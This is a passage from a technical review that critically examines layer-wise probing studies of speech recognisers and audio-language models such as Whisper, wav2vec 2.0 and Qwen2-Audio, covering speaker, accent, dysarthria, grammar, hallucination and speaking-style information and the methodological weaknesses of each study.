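A recogniser should produce the same text whoever is speaking, so its later layers might discard information about the speaker's voice. Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) tested this in *What Does a Network Layer Hear?* by turning hidden states back into sound. For each layer of several CTC recognisers, they trained a small network to reconstruct the spectrogram frame by frame, then converted the spectrogram to audio. An automatic speaker-verification system judged whether pairs of reconstructed recordings came from the same person.

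The measure was the equal error rate, the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the system scored 3.3 per cent on the original recordings. On speech rebuilt from one recogniser's layers, the rate rose from 4.4 per cent at the first convolution to 16.5 at the first recurrent layer, 30.0 at the third and 48.1 at the fifth. Human listeners also found voices rebuilt from the deeper layers hard to tell apart, although this test used only ten sets of recordings per layer.

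These results show that the reconstructed voices became alike, but the hidden states may still have contained information about the speaker. The reconstruction network learned to minimise its average error, and predicting an average voice keeps that error low when a hidden state gives only weak clues to the real one. A classifier trained directly on the hidden states might still have used those clues to identify the speakers.

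In *How Accents Confound*, Prasad and Jyothi (2020) used recordings in seven accents to study a convolutional and recurrent recogniser trained on US-accented English. Accent information also seemed to be concentrated early, mostly in the first recurrent layer. Prasad and Jyothi suggested that engineers could use this finding to make the later layers less sensitive to accent.

Newer encoders do not follow this pattern. In the encoding-probe study of wav2vec 2.0, an ordinary linear probe identified speakers best at the last layer. Researchers have also found that gender and accent are easiest to decode well past the middle of Whisper's encoder.

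### Gender, recording quality, accent and meaning in Whisper

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) probed Whisper's encoder for four properties. They averaged the encoder's hidden states over time and trained linear probes on the 32 encoder layers of Whisper-large-v3. The paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, also covers Whisper's decoder and experiments that alter its hidden states.

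| Property | Layer 0 | Best layer | Accuracy there | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 55.5% | 25 | 94.6% | about 50% |
| LibriSpeech "clean" or "other" | 58.4% | 27 | 90.0% | about 50% |
| Accent, four classes | not reported | 22 | 97.0% | 25% |
| Meaning, pairs of categories | not reported | last | 85.6% | 50% |

Glazer and colleagues report no control task or untrained network for any of these. They also chose each best layer by its test accuracy, which favours layers that happened to do well on that sample. The exact layer numbers are therefore less reliable than the general rise.

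The gender result is the most secure. The probe was trained on 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings and tested on 500 from a part of the corpus that shares no speakers with the rest, so memorising voices could not have helped it. But that part has only 40 speakers, so misjudging a single voice could lower the score by about 2.5 points. The input does contain information about gender, since a spectrogram shows the pitch differences between most men's and women's voices. The low score at layer 0 may simply mean that a linear probe on an average over time cannot extract it.

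Glazer and colleagues also asked Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model with the same encoder, to identify the speaker's gender. It answered correctly 87.8 per cent of the time, and they concluded that the model encodes more information than its answers show. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on 2,000 labelled examples while the model was given only a question.

Glazer and colleagues describe their second result as separating clean from noisy speech, but LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other" labels are based on word error rate. In 2015 the corpus's creators transcribed it with an existing recogniser, ranked the speakers by error rate and assigned roughly the better half to "clean" and the rest to "other". Background noise can raise a speaker's error rate, but so can an unfamiliar accent, a fast pace or an unusual voice. The probe therefore shows that Whisper's hidden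 states separate speakers by how accurately an older recogniser transcribed them. Adding measured amounts of noise to the same recordings would test for noise itself, and Li, Yuan and Lee had already prepared test data that way.

The accent probe was trained on 2,400 recordings and tested on 337, from speakers with New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African and Indian accents. Glazer and colleagues do not report whether the same people appear in both sets. If they do, the probe could have memorised which accent goes with each voice, as in the invented example of Scottish and Irish speakers.

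The paper's appendix gives further reason to doubt the 97 per cent figure. It lists 79.0 per cent at layer 20, 82.5 at layer 25 and 78.5 at layer 31. If these and the 97 per cent came from a single experiment, the score would have risen 18 points within two layers and then fallen almost 15 within three, which is implausible. The per-class scores in the appendix are all multiples of two per cent, as they would be with a test set of 200 recordings, 50 per class, rather than 337. The two sets of figures probably come from different test sets. The appendix scores are still far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and they too rise towards the upper layers.

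To test for meaning, Glazer and colleagues had a synthetic voice speak words from categories such as fruits, tools, countries and professions, with 50 words in each. Linear probes learned to tell two categories apart, and did so better at deeper layers. They titled this part of the paper "Whisper Encoder Understands Semantics".

Words in a category often sound alike, though. Many country names end in "ia" or "land", and many professions in "er" or "ist". Sound could explain why countries were the easiest category, averaging 91.2 per cent, but it fits academic subjects less well, which averaged only 73.0 per cent despite often ending in "ology" or "ics". Separating meaning from sound would require training the same probe on the words' phonemes and measuring how much the hidden states add. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence of meaning. The number of comparisons is also uncertain,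 because the paper gives 66 pairs in one place and 47 in another, while its eleven listed categories would make 55.

### A consonant that the speaker leaves out

Researchers can test encoders more closely by probing for properties of single sounds. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang used interviews with African American speakers from Washington and Detroit, who often shorten "test" to "tes". Such reductions raise speech recognisers' error rates. The data contained 6,760 words, about half of them reduced, from recordings of 156 speakers. The self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 base model and the encoder of Whisper-small are easy to compare because each has 12 layers of 768 numbers.

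The first probe classified pronunciations as reduced or full. Its accuracy was about 70 to 80 per cent, compared with 46 to 53 per cent with shuffled labels. For wav2vec 2.0, accuracy peaked at layer 5, fell, recovered around layer 9 and declined again after layer 10. For Whisper, it rose and then stayed roughly level.

Mojarad and Tang trained a second probe on words whose final "nt" or "nd" speakers had reduced to "n". The probe used the hidden states of the "n" to predict which cluster the word should have had. Tested on fully pronounced words, it reached about 93.5 per cent accuracy with wav2vec 2.0 and 95 per cent with Whisper, both at layer 9. They concluded that the models restore the missing consonant, much as human listeners do.

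A simpler explanation is that the probe recognised the words. "Went" always belongs to the "nt" group, however it is pronounced. Mojarad and Tang used different speakers for training and testing but do not report using different words. They also allowed up to 50 reduced and 50 full examples of each word, so a probe could learn the answer for "went" from reduced examples and repeat it for full ones. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this. The sound may also help the probe, since English speakers usually shorten a vowel and "n" before "t". Testing on words absent from the training data would rule out word recognition as an explanation, and training a probe on the spectrogram would show how much the sound contributes.

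Mojarad and Tang attribute the lower scores for detecting reduction to a gradual transition between full and reduced forms. Labeling errors could also explain the gap between the two probes. Software assigned the reduction labels by choosing whichever pronunciation best matched the audio, and it must have made mistakes. The "nt" and "nd" labels came from a dictionary, so they were almost certainly more accurate.

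A third experiment adapted a method from psycholinguistics in which people hear gradually longer pieces of a word. Mojarad and Tang gave the probe the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of the first consonant. The probe could still detect reduction well, which they took as a sign that speakers pronounce the "s" differently when a "t" follows. However, the encoder had already processed the whole utterance, and each of its layers mixes information across frames, so early frames of the "s" could contain information about the "t". Cutting off the audio before it enters the encoder would have made the test comparable to the one with human listeners.

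### Grammar in 116,300 pairs of sentences

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, looked for much more abstract properties. They used minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one word or ending, with one acceptable and the other not. A synthetic voice read 116,300 pairs, which made up 67 tasks on grammar and four on concepts:

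| Level | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Mark figured out that most governments appreciate Steve. | Mark figured out who most governments appreciate Steve. |
| Syntax and meaning | Even Suzanne has really joked around. | Even Suzanne has ever joked around. |
| Word form | The hospital appreciates Claire. | The hospitals appreciates Claire. |
| Concepts | A kettle is used for boiling. | A hammer is used for boiling. |

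For every layer of 16 models, He and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether the sentence was acceptable. Self-supervised models scored above 90 per cent on syntax, between 80 and 90 on word form and only around 60 on concepts. These models were trained without text, yet they did better than the encoders of speech recognisers. He and colleagues concluded that speech models encode form more robustly than meaning, and that models can gain rich grammatical knowledge from audio alone.

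The design does not support such a strong conclusion. Minimal pairs work well for testing which of two sentences a language model assigns a higher probability, but a classifier trained on them can rely on a shortcut. If the unacceptable sentences in a task contain "ever" and the acceptable ones contain "really", the probe only has to detect a word. That would not work on the concept tasks, because "hammer" is wrong in a sentence about boiling but right in one about nails. The shortcut could therefore produce much of the gap between form and meaning.

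Differences in how the words sound would also explain why syntax became decodable in the lower-middle layers but word form only near the top, although one would expect a model to recognise word endings before sentence structure. "Ever" and "really" sound very different, while "hospital" and "hospitals" differ by one short consonant, which almost disappears when averaged over the sentence.

Probes on untrained copies of the networks, with random weights, beat chance on many syntax tasks but not on concepts. This also suggests that probes can use distinctive words as a shortcut on syntax tasks, since random layers have not learned grammar but can preserve how a word sounds. When He and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random vectors, accuracy fell to chance. That control cannot detect the shortcut because it removes the word information too, but a bag-of-words baseline would.

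To allow for the untrained scores, He and colleagues calculated an adjusted score:

S = A_trained × (1 + (0.5 − A_untrained) / 0.5) = 2 × A_trained × (1 − A_untrained)

In an invented example, the correction leaves a trained accuracy of 0.90 unchanged if the untrained network is at chance, but lowers it to 0.63 if the untrained network reaches 0.65. That is barely above the result for a concept that scores 0.60 with an untrained score of 0.50.

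The adjustment also changed how self-supervised encoders compared with recognisers. Raw accuracy fell sharply in the last layers of the self-supervised encoders but not in those of the recognisers. Adjusted scores fell in the last layers of one group of recognisers too, while those for Whisper and the Qwen audio encoders kept rising.

Self-supervised models may have beaten recognisers for other reasons. The recognisers in that group were trained only on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of speech, while the large HuBERT model was trained on some 60,000 hours. Whisper was trained on far more data than either, but it pads every recording to 30 seconds. A three-second sentence fills a tenth of its frames, so averaging over the full window would dilute a single word ten times as much as in HuBERT.

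### Dysarthric speech

Dysarthria is a disorder of the nerves or brain that makes speech slurred, uneven or hard to understand. In *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment*, Yue, Kayande and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on all 24 encoder layers of Whisper-medium to separate dysarthric from typical speech. Layers 13 to 15 gave the best results, with a peak accuracy of 94.4 per cent. Unusually for this field, they also probed the input spectrogram features, which scored between 75.2 and 82.8 per cent, depending on the number of features and whether they included pitch.

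The recordings came from only 15 people, eight of them with dysarthria. Yue and colleagues gave each fold the same mix of classes, but they do not report keeping each speaker's recordings in a single fold. The probe could have learned which voices belonged to which group. Two other measures, which need no classifier, peaked at about the same layer, but they don't rule out this explanation because they rely on the same labels.

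Muthu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR*. Their data contained 133 hours of Mandarin from 44 speakers with dysarthria, and no speaker appeared in more than one split. For every recording, they generated two synthetic versions with the same words, one imitating the speaker and one in a neutral voice, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the comparison.

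They trained probes for phonemes and phoneme boundaries on the dysarthric speech and tested them on all three versions. These are the results for the encoder of Whisper-small:

| Measure | Dysarthric | Synthetic, same voice | Synthetic, neutral voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's character error rate | 90.0% | 36.5% | 29.6% |
| Phoneme error rate, layer 12 | 66% | 26% | 4% |
| Phoneme boundaries, best F1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

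The phoneme probe made few errors on clear speech, even though it was never trained on any. Its poor result on dysarthric speech therefore comes mainly from the recordings, or from speakers saying something different from the transcript, rather than from a weak probe. The boundary scores are less informative because the software that marked the boundaries was trained mostly on typical speech, so many of the labels on dysarthric recordings may be wrong.

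Phoneme errors fell quickly up to about layer 6 and then changed little. Muthu and colleagues next tested whether engineers can use such profiles to choose which layer to train further. They added a small set of trainable weights to one layer at a time. Adapting only layer 7 reduced the character error rate on dysarthric speech to 68.6 per cent, close to the 64.4 per cent they reached by adapting all twelve layers. They concluded that the middle layers are the best ones to adapt.

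Adapting the middle layers worked better than adapting the top ones. Adapting only layer 12 left the error rate at 80.4 per cent. But the middle layers had almost no advantage over the bottom ones. Adapting only layer 1 gave an error rate of 70.0 per cent, and results varied by about eight points between repeated runs. Layer 12 was the worst layer to adapt, even though it was among the best for decoding phonemes. Changing an early layer alters the input to every layer above it, which may matter more for adaptation than what a probe can decode there.

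### What depends on depth and what on training

Researchers often describe a self-supervised encoder as moving from sound to language across its layers. According to Mojarad and Tang's summary of a 2021 analysis of wav2vec 2.0 by Pasad, Chou and Livescu, acoustic detail dominates the early Transformer layers, phonetic information peaks in the middle, and higher layers increasingly reflect words and their meaning. In 2024, Shams, Gessinger and colleagues trained MLP probes to predict how and where speakers form each consonant and whether it is voiced (*Are Articulatory Feature Overlaps Shrouded in Speech Embeddings?*). Layer 9 of wav2vec 2.0 gave the best results overall, while the input to the Transformer and the last layer gave the worst.

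| Encoder and number of layers | Property | Best layer | Later layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, 7 recurrent | Phone | 5 (of the recurrent layers) | Fall | Belinkov and Glass |
| wav2vec 2.0, 12 | Place, manner, voicing | 9 | Low at 12 | Shams and colleagues |
| wav2vec 2.0, 12 | "nt" or "nd" | 9 | Sharp fall after 10 | Mojarad and Tang |
| Whisper-small, 12 | "nt" or "nd" | 9 | Moderate fall, then level | Mojarad and Tang |
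| Whisper-small, 12 | Mandarin phonemes | Little change after 6 | Level | Muthu and colleagues |
| Whisper-medium, 24 | Dysarthria | 13–15 | Slight fall | Yue and colleagues |

The most consistent finding is that phonetic properties become easier to decode up to the middle of a Transformer encoder or somewhat beyond. This holds for wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, for English and Mandarin, and for several kinds of probe. The layer where decoding peaks is less consistent. Roll and colleagues found the peak much earlier in Conformers than in ordinary Transformers.

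How scores change after the peak seems to depend on the training objective. The last layer of wav2vec 2.0 has to identify a hidden piece of audio, and the last layer of a CTC model has to line up letters with frames. Both tasks may push the final hidden states into a format specific to the task. Whisper's encoder passes its output to a multi-layer decoder, so its final states need less specialization, and its scores stay higher. This explanation fits the table, but the models also differ in size, data and architecture. A fairer comparison uses one network before and after further training. In the encoding-probe study, training wav2vec 2.0 on transcripts increased the contribution of phonetic features in its upper layers and reduced that of the speaker.

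Evidence about speaker information depends more on the method. Speech reconstructed from the last layer of a 2019 recogniser retained almost nothing of the speaker's voice, but classifiers easily identify speakers or their gender from the upper layers of newer encoders. No study has applied both methods to the same network, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the methods.

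Averaging over time can change a result just as much. He and colleagues compared sentence averages with single frames from the beginning, middle and end of the recording. The average gave the best accuracy overall, and the first frame usually did better than the last, even though both can contain information from the entire sentence. Averaging over a sentence would lower accuracy when probing for a single phone, because it would mix that phone with all the others.

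An extreme probe score can indicate a problem with the method. The best phoneme probe that Roll and colleagues trained on Whisper large-v3 was only 6.3 per cent accurate. Yet Muthu and colleagues recovered Mandarin phonemes from the much smaller Whisper-small with an error rate of 4 per cent on clear synthetic speech, using a probe that processed the whole sequence of frames and did not require phoneme timings in advance. The larger model transcribes more accurately, so it is unlikely to lack phoneme information. A fault in the labels, the timing or the probe is a better explanation, and running both kinds of probe on the same Whisper model would help to identify it.

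## What probes find in decoders and audio-language models

Each layer of Whisper's encoder always computes 1,500 hidden states for 30 seconds of audio. A decoder layer computes one for each text token, so the number can range from a handful for a transcript like "Thank you" to more than a hundred for fast speech. Each decoder state draws on the tokens already generated, through self-attention, and on the encoder's output for the whole recording, through cross-attention.

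A decoder probe can therefore succeed from the text alone. Suppose Whisper transcribes background noise and the transcript ends in "thanks for watching". The decoder state at the last token will reflect those words, and a probe can learn from its training data that Whisper often invents them, even if the state contains no information about the sound. The natural control is a classifier that receives only the transcript.

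In many audio-language models, audio vectors go into the same sequence as the text, so the decoder computes hidden states for segments of audio as well as for text tokens. A "decoder probe" can mean a probe on text positions or on audio positions, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Which token to probe

A decoder processes its sequence in order, so each state can reflect only what came before it, not a mistake made later. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), which looks for false answers from text models, distinguishes probes that run before the model has written anything from probes on the second-last token of the finished answer. Probes that run before the model writes could prevent a bad answer instead of only flagging it afterwards.

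Glazer and colleagues asked whether Whisper's hallucinations, fluent text with no basis in the audio, can be predicted "in advance". They probed the model at the marker that ends the transcript, when Whisper has already written all of the text, so their probe doesn't test prediction in advance. It could still help decide which transcripts a person should check.

They also used the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. It applies the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there. On 100 recordings in each of six languages, the probability of the token Whisper finally chose stayed low until about layer 20 of 32 and then rose sharply.

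The choice may already be encoded at layer 15 in a format that the output layer can't decode, because the output layer was trained on the last layer's hidden states. At layer 1, the lens gave Whisper's top candidate a probability of 1, which fell quickly in the following layers. This is unlikely to reflect a real decision, so the lens is unreliable at least in the early layers. A probe trained to predict the final token would show whether the middle layers already contain the answer.

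### Telling good transcripts from bad ones

For their main decoder probe, Glazer and colleagues transcribed two collections, LibriSpeech and Common Voice, with Whisper-large-v3 and with the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio. They took transcripts with a word error rate of zero and those with the highest rates, and trained a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. Both groups had the same distribution of text lengths, so the probe could not succeed by measuring length. Accuracy was highest at layer 22 in all four cases:

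| Model | LibriSpeech | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.2% | 83.6% |

Glazer and colleagues say they combined 150 perfect transcripts with the 200 worst ones into a set of 400, but 150 and 200 make 350. The conference version repeats these figures. The reported scores suggest that neither total is right. Nearly all the test accuracies for Whisper on LibriSpeech are multiples of 1/90 (0.622 is 56/90 and 0.900 is 81/90), and the training accuracies are multiples of 1/210. A 70/30 split of 300 transcripts would put 210 in the training set and 90 in the test set, so there were probably 150 of each kind.

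If so, the best score means the probe classified 84 of 90 test transcripts correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 86 to 97 per cent, but this does not account for choosing the best layer by test score. The probe classified only three more transcripts correctly at layer 22 than at layer 10, and five more than at layer 20. These differences are too small to establish that layer 22 is best, so its appearance in all four results is weak evidence that the two models encode transcript quality in the same way. The tests also differed between the models, because each probe was tested on separating its own model's best transcripts from its worst.

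The probe classified all its training examples correctly at several layers, including layer 22. This was expected, because each hidden state has 1,280 numbers and there were only about 210 examples. A linear probe can nearly always separate so few points in so many dimensions, even with random labels, so only the test scores are informative.

A larger problem is that Glazer and colleagues treat a high word error rate as a sign of hallucination. If Whisper gets one name wrong in a three-word sentence, the error rate is 33 per cent even though it has invented nothing, whereas adding six fictitious words to a 40-word sentence gives a rate of only 15 per cent. Whisper makes few errors on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, so its worst transcripts of them probably include many ordinary recognition errors. The probe therefore detects unusually bad transcripts, which may not be hallucinations.

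### Hallucinations labelled by people

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, repeated the test with human judgements. They used data from *HALAS* (2026), in which annotators marked hallucinations in seven recognisers' transcripts of company earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. Of Whisper-large-v3's 3,611 transcripts, 858 contained a hallucination, and another 18 contained hallucinations with repeated phrases.

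Jasiński and colleagues measured how often a detector ranks a transcript with a hallucination above one without, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Word error rate, which requires the correct transcript, scored only about 80 per cent, so it is related to hallucination but is a poor measure of it.

A linear probe on the end marker reached 81 per cent at layer 14. Probes on the average hidden state over all tokens reached 81 per cent at layer 16, and probes on the average change from one token to the next reached 82 per cent at layer 15. Scores were lower in the first six and last five layers, with little variation between them. For comparison, a probe that is 93 per cent accurate on two equally common classes would normally score at least 93 on this measure.

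The labels are only one reason for the lower result. Glazer and colleagues made their task easier by leaving out every transcript of medium quality, and audiobooks are simpler than telephone conferences. Jasiński and colleagues also kept all recordings of a speaker in the same fold, so their probes could not benefit from recognising voices.

A recurrent network that processed the whole sequence of hidden states did better than the linear probes. On the test set, it found 66.7 per cent of the hallucinations, and 58.1 per cent of the transcripts it flagged contained one. Its F1 score there was 62.1, about equal to that of a classifier with access to the correct transcripts. Jasiński and colleagues say in one passage that the network beat this classifier by 65.5 to 62.8, but 65.5 is the network's cross-validation score.

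They also tested a classifier based on text, which the earlier study did not. It used only measures of the transcript, such as its speed, its repetitions and how improbable it was under a language model, and had an F1 score of 37.7. Whisper's own confidence measures scored 23.6. The hidden states therefore contain useful information that these simple measures do not capture. Some of that information could still come from the text, because the recurrent network received a representation of every word, while the text classifier received only a few summary numbers. Training the same network on the words alone would be a stricter control.

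All the detectors did poorly on single invented words such as "was" or "The". The probe's recall rose to 75 per cent on recordings longer than eight seconds, which give it more tokens.

### Speech and non-speech

Glazer and colleagues also trained probes to tell speech from other sounds. They used 400 speech recordings and 400 non-speech recordings, focusing on non-speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. Linear probes on the final token were 100 per cent accurate from layer 10 to layer 28. They concluded that Whisper encodes the difference as "a fundamental, linearly separable distinction".

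The speech came from LibriSpeech, Common Voice and Multilingual LibriSpeech. The other sounds came from MUSAN, FSD50K and AudioCaps, plus artificial white noise. No dataset contributed to both classes, so the probe could have relied on loudness, recording equipment or file compression. The transcripts may also have differed, since Whisper's hallucinations on noise include many stock phrases. A perfect score does not distinguish between these explanations. Testing the probe on speech and silence from the same recordings, or on datasets it wasn't trained on, would make a clip's source less useful as a cue.

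It would not be surprising if Whisper encoded the difference between speech and noise, because its training included predicting a special marker for segments without speech. A more useful question is why it transcribes some noises and not others. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) compares decoder states for noises that led to invented text with those for noises that Whisper correctly left blank. Neither group contains speech, so the difference between speech and noise cannot explain a difference between the groups. A probe for this comparison would have to use a token from before the transcript begins, because after that point only one group has text.

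### "Pick up" in the encoder and the decoder

People may assemble a phrase like "pick up" from two words or retrieve it from memory as one unit. Psycholinguists have found that listeners are slower to notice "up" in very common phrases of this kind than in moderately common ones, which suggests that they store the very common ones whole. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) looked for a similar effect in several text models and in Whisper-small.

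One study trained linear probes to distinguish "up" from other words, using examples of "up" with no verb before it, such as "the road up the hill". It then applied the probes to 1,460 combinations of a verb and "up" and recorded each probe's score before conversion to a probability. If a model stores common phrases whole, the score should fall as a phrase becomes more frequent, or as "up" becomes more predictable from the verb.

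For Whisper's encoder, Houghton and colleagues averaged the frames in which the speaker said "up". For the decoder, they supplied the correct transcript and used the single state at the token "up". Their regression also allowed for the duration of the word, because speakers shorten words in common phrases. These are the changes in score per standard deviation at the last layer, with 95 per cent intervals:

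| Part of Whisper | Frequency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.14) | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.02) |
| Decoder | −0.18 (−0.29 to −0.06) | −0.70 (−0.83 to −0.58) |

The decoder results fit the prediction, but the encoder shows no clear effect of either variable. Houghton and colleagues base their explanation on the encoder's other layers, where frequent phrases scored lower early on and slightly higher at the end. They suggest that "up" sounds more variable in frequent phrases, that early layers preserve this variation, and that later layers remove it.

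The difference in inputs may matter more. The decoder receives the verb as a text token immediately before "up", and it is trained to use one word to predict the next. The encoder receives only audio, so its frames for "up" can include information from the verb's sound, but its input doesn't identify the verb as directly. Giving the decoder the same audio with a different verb in the transcript would show how much of the effect comes from the text.

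The effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because the scores come from separately trained probes. They are also small in absolute terms. The decoder probe's average score of 6.15 corresponds to a probability of 99.8 per cent that the word is "up". Raising predictability by one standard deviation lowers this to 99.6 per cent, so "up" remains easy to recognise even in predictable phrases.

Houghton and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence that Whisper stores phrases as wholes. But any decoder that uses context should represent "up" differently after different verbs, and common phrases such as "give up" are also more likely to have a meaning of their own. To test the second possibility, the researchers retrained the probes on words that merely contain the sound, such as "couple". Predictability still had a similar effect in the decoder (−0.78), but the effect of frequency disappeared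 (0.05, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.22), which they attribute to the correlation between predictability and frequency. The evidence for an effect of predictability is therefore solid, but the frequency effect depends on how they trained the probe.

### From the encoder to the answer

A transcript doesn't show whether the speaker whispered or laughed, and Whisper's decoder seems to encode voices rather weakly. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) probed the text-token states at decoder layer 16 of Whisper-large-v3. A one-layer probe for the speaker's identity scored 38.8, and a probe for pitch scored 27.5. They then trained Whisper further, adding a second network to reconstruct the spectrogram from the text tokens and these states. The scores rose to 79.3 for identity and 46.8 for pitch, so text-token states can contain much more information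 about the voice if training requires it.

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced speaking style through entire audio-language models. They used recordings from Expresso, in which four people speak the same sentences in different styles, so a probe cannot identify the style from the words. The study covered seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. Each linear probe was trained on three speakers and tested on the fourth, so it could not rely on memorised voices either. Four speakers acting out styles are still a narrow basis for claims about speech in general.

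Koduru and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all audio positions. In the late encoder layers of all four models, the probes were 82 to 85 per cent accurate, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was already around 50 per cent at layer 0, so much of the result needs little processing. The study didn't probe an untrained network, so we don't know how much more comes from the architecture. For Whisper-large-v2, accuracy peaked at 83.5 per cent at layer 24 and fell to 81.6 per cent at the last layer, although Koduru and colleagues describe it as rising steadily to the last layer.

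The other three models pass the encoder's output to a language model, and Koduru and colleagues also asked them to describe the speaker's tone. Qwen2-Audio outputs text only. Qwen2.5-Omni generates speech as well, and Chroma-4B can imitate a voice. These are the percentages for the probes and for the models' answers:

| Model | Best encoder layer | Projector | Start of decoder | Middle | End | Answers |
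|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 53.7 |
| Chroma-4B | 85.3 | none | 57.2 | 79.9 | 59.5 | 22.6 |

The projector is the adapter between the encoder and the language model. In Qwen2-Audio it is a single linear map from 1,280 numbers to 4,096. Koduru and colleagues found that the projector greatly changed the geometry of the hidden states but hardly affected the probe's performance, and concluded that it reorganises information about style without removing it. This is correct, but almost any linear map to a larger space, even a random one, would preserve the information a linear probe could use. The projector receives the encoder's final output rather than that of its best layer, so the drop from 82.0 to 78.5 does not measure the projector's effect.

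Style remains equally decodable to the end of Qwen2-Audio's decoder but slowly becomes less decodable in Qwen2.5-Omni's. Chroma has the strangest pattern, a fall to 57.2 per cent followed by a recovery to 79.9. Koduru and colleagues say that style "collapses completely" before the low point and that the later layers partly reconstruct it from context. The words cannot supply that context, because they are the same in every style. Some information about style must have survived in a form that the probe missed, or reached the later layers by another route. An MLP probe did no better at the low point, so averaging over the audio positions may have hidden the information. Koduru and colleagues also left out the 36 layers just before the low point, reasoning that the hidden states for different styles were almost identical in geometry there. But their result for Whisper shows that a probe can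 decode style even when the hidden states are that similar.

Style is more decodable at the end of the decoder in Qwen2-Audio than in Qwen2.5-Omni, yet Qwen2.5-Omni answers correctly almost three times as often. Koduru and colleagues attribute its better answers to its training in generating speech. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their projector, language model and training data.

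### Can a probe be compared with an answer?

Koduru and colleagues treat the gap between 82–85 per cent for the probes and 20–54 per cent for the models' answers as their central result, but the probes and the models were tested differently. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and chose among seven styles. The models were given no examples. Their prompt was "Describe the tone briefly", followed by seven suggestions that included "neutral" and "angry" but not "enunciated", and a program then sorted each answer by keyword.

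The keyword list has no category for "default" or "enunciated", although the models supposedly got up to 67 and 52 per cent of these right, respectively. Presumably the program accepted "neutral" for both. If so, a model that always answered "neutral" would score 28.6 per cent (two styles out of seven), more than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma, and the stated chance level of 14.3 per cent is too low a baseline. The list also includes categories that are never correct, such as "sleepy" and "disgusted". Qwen2.5-Omni described one sad recording as sleepy, which is a reasonable description of slow, quiet speech but counts as an error.

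For a fairer measure that does not depend on matching names, Koduru and colleagues calculated the normalised mutual information between the answer category and the true style, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It was 0.374 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.047 for Chroma and 0.006 for Qwen2-Audio. A model that consistently used the wrong word for each style would still score high, but Qwen2-Audio's answers are almost unrelated to the style, so vocabulary cannot explain its gap. Mismatched names could account for a substantial part of Qwen2.5-Omni's gap.

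Koduru and colleagues also used mutual information to divide the models into two types. They measured how strongly each model's answers depended on the sentence and on the style, then calculated the sentence's share of the total. The share was 97.7 per cent for Qwen2-Audio, 84.4 for Chroma and 27.2 for Qwen2.5-Omni, and they called the first two content-driven. This measure favours content because there are far more sentences than styles. They corrected for this by grouping the sentences into seven clusters. The models stayed in the same order, but Chroma's share fell to 31.8 per cent, so its classification as content-driven depends on the method.

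Keyword matching may have inflated these shares too. The prompt also asked what the person was saying, so many answers probably repeated the sentence. If the program searched the entire answer, it would have found "happy" in a transcript of "Happy reading!" whatever tone the model described. Koduru and colleagues report that the sentences for which every model gave the same tone in all seven styles all contained explicit emotion words. They take this as support for their measure, but such a scoring error would produce the same pattern.

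One could make the comparison more even by learning the relation between answers and styles from three speakers and testing it on the fourth, as with the probes. If "sleepy" usually went with sad speech, it would then count as a correct answer for sad speech. One could also probe the last token before the answer instead of the audio positions, since the model computes its first word from that token's state. A high score at the audio positions and a low one at that token would show that the information had not reached the position where the model begins its answer.

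### Two accounts of the same decoder

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper loss in Qwen2.5-Omni. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, they trained linear probes for the speaker's age, gender and emotion on this model and on Kimi-Audio, again averaging over the audio positions. Accuracy was high in decoder layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and kept falling almost to chance. The accuracy of a probe for the meaning of spoken commands instead rose sharply at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. The researchers concluded that the models suppress information about the speaker as they begin to process content.

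In *Heard but Not Heeded*, probes for style on Qwen2.5-Omni were still 73.6 per cent accurate at the last of its 28 decoder layers. Yang and colleagues probed different properties, and whispering or laughing changes the sound more than many emotions do. They also used only 100 recordings for each value of a property, such as "child" or "adult", compared with thousands in the Expresso study. With so few examples, a probe may miss information that is still present but harder to extract. Training the probes on larger samples of the same recordings would show whether the drop at layer 7 remains.

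### A model without an encoder

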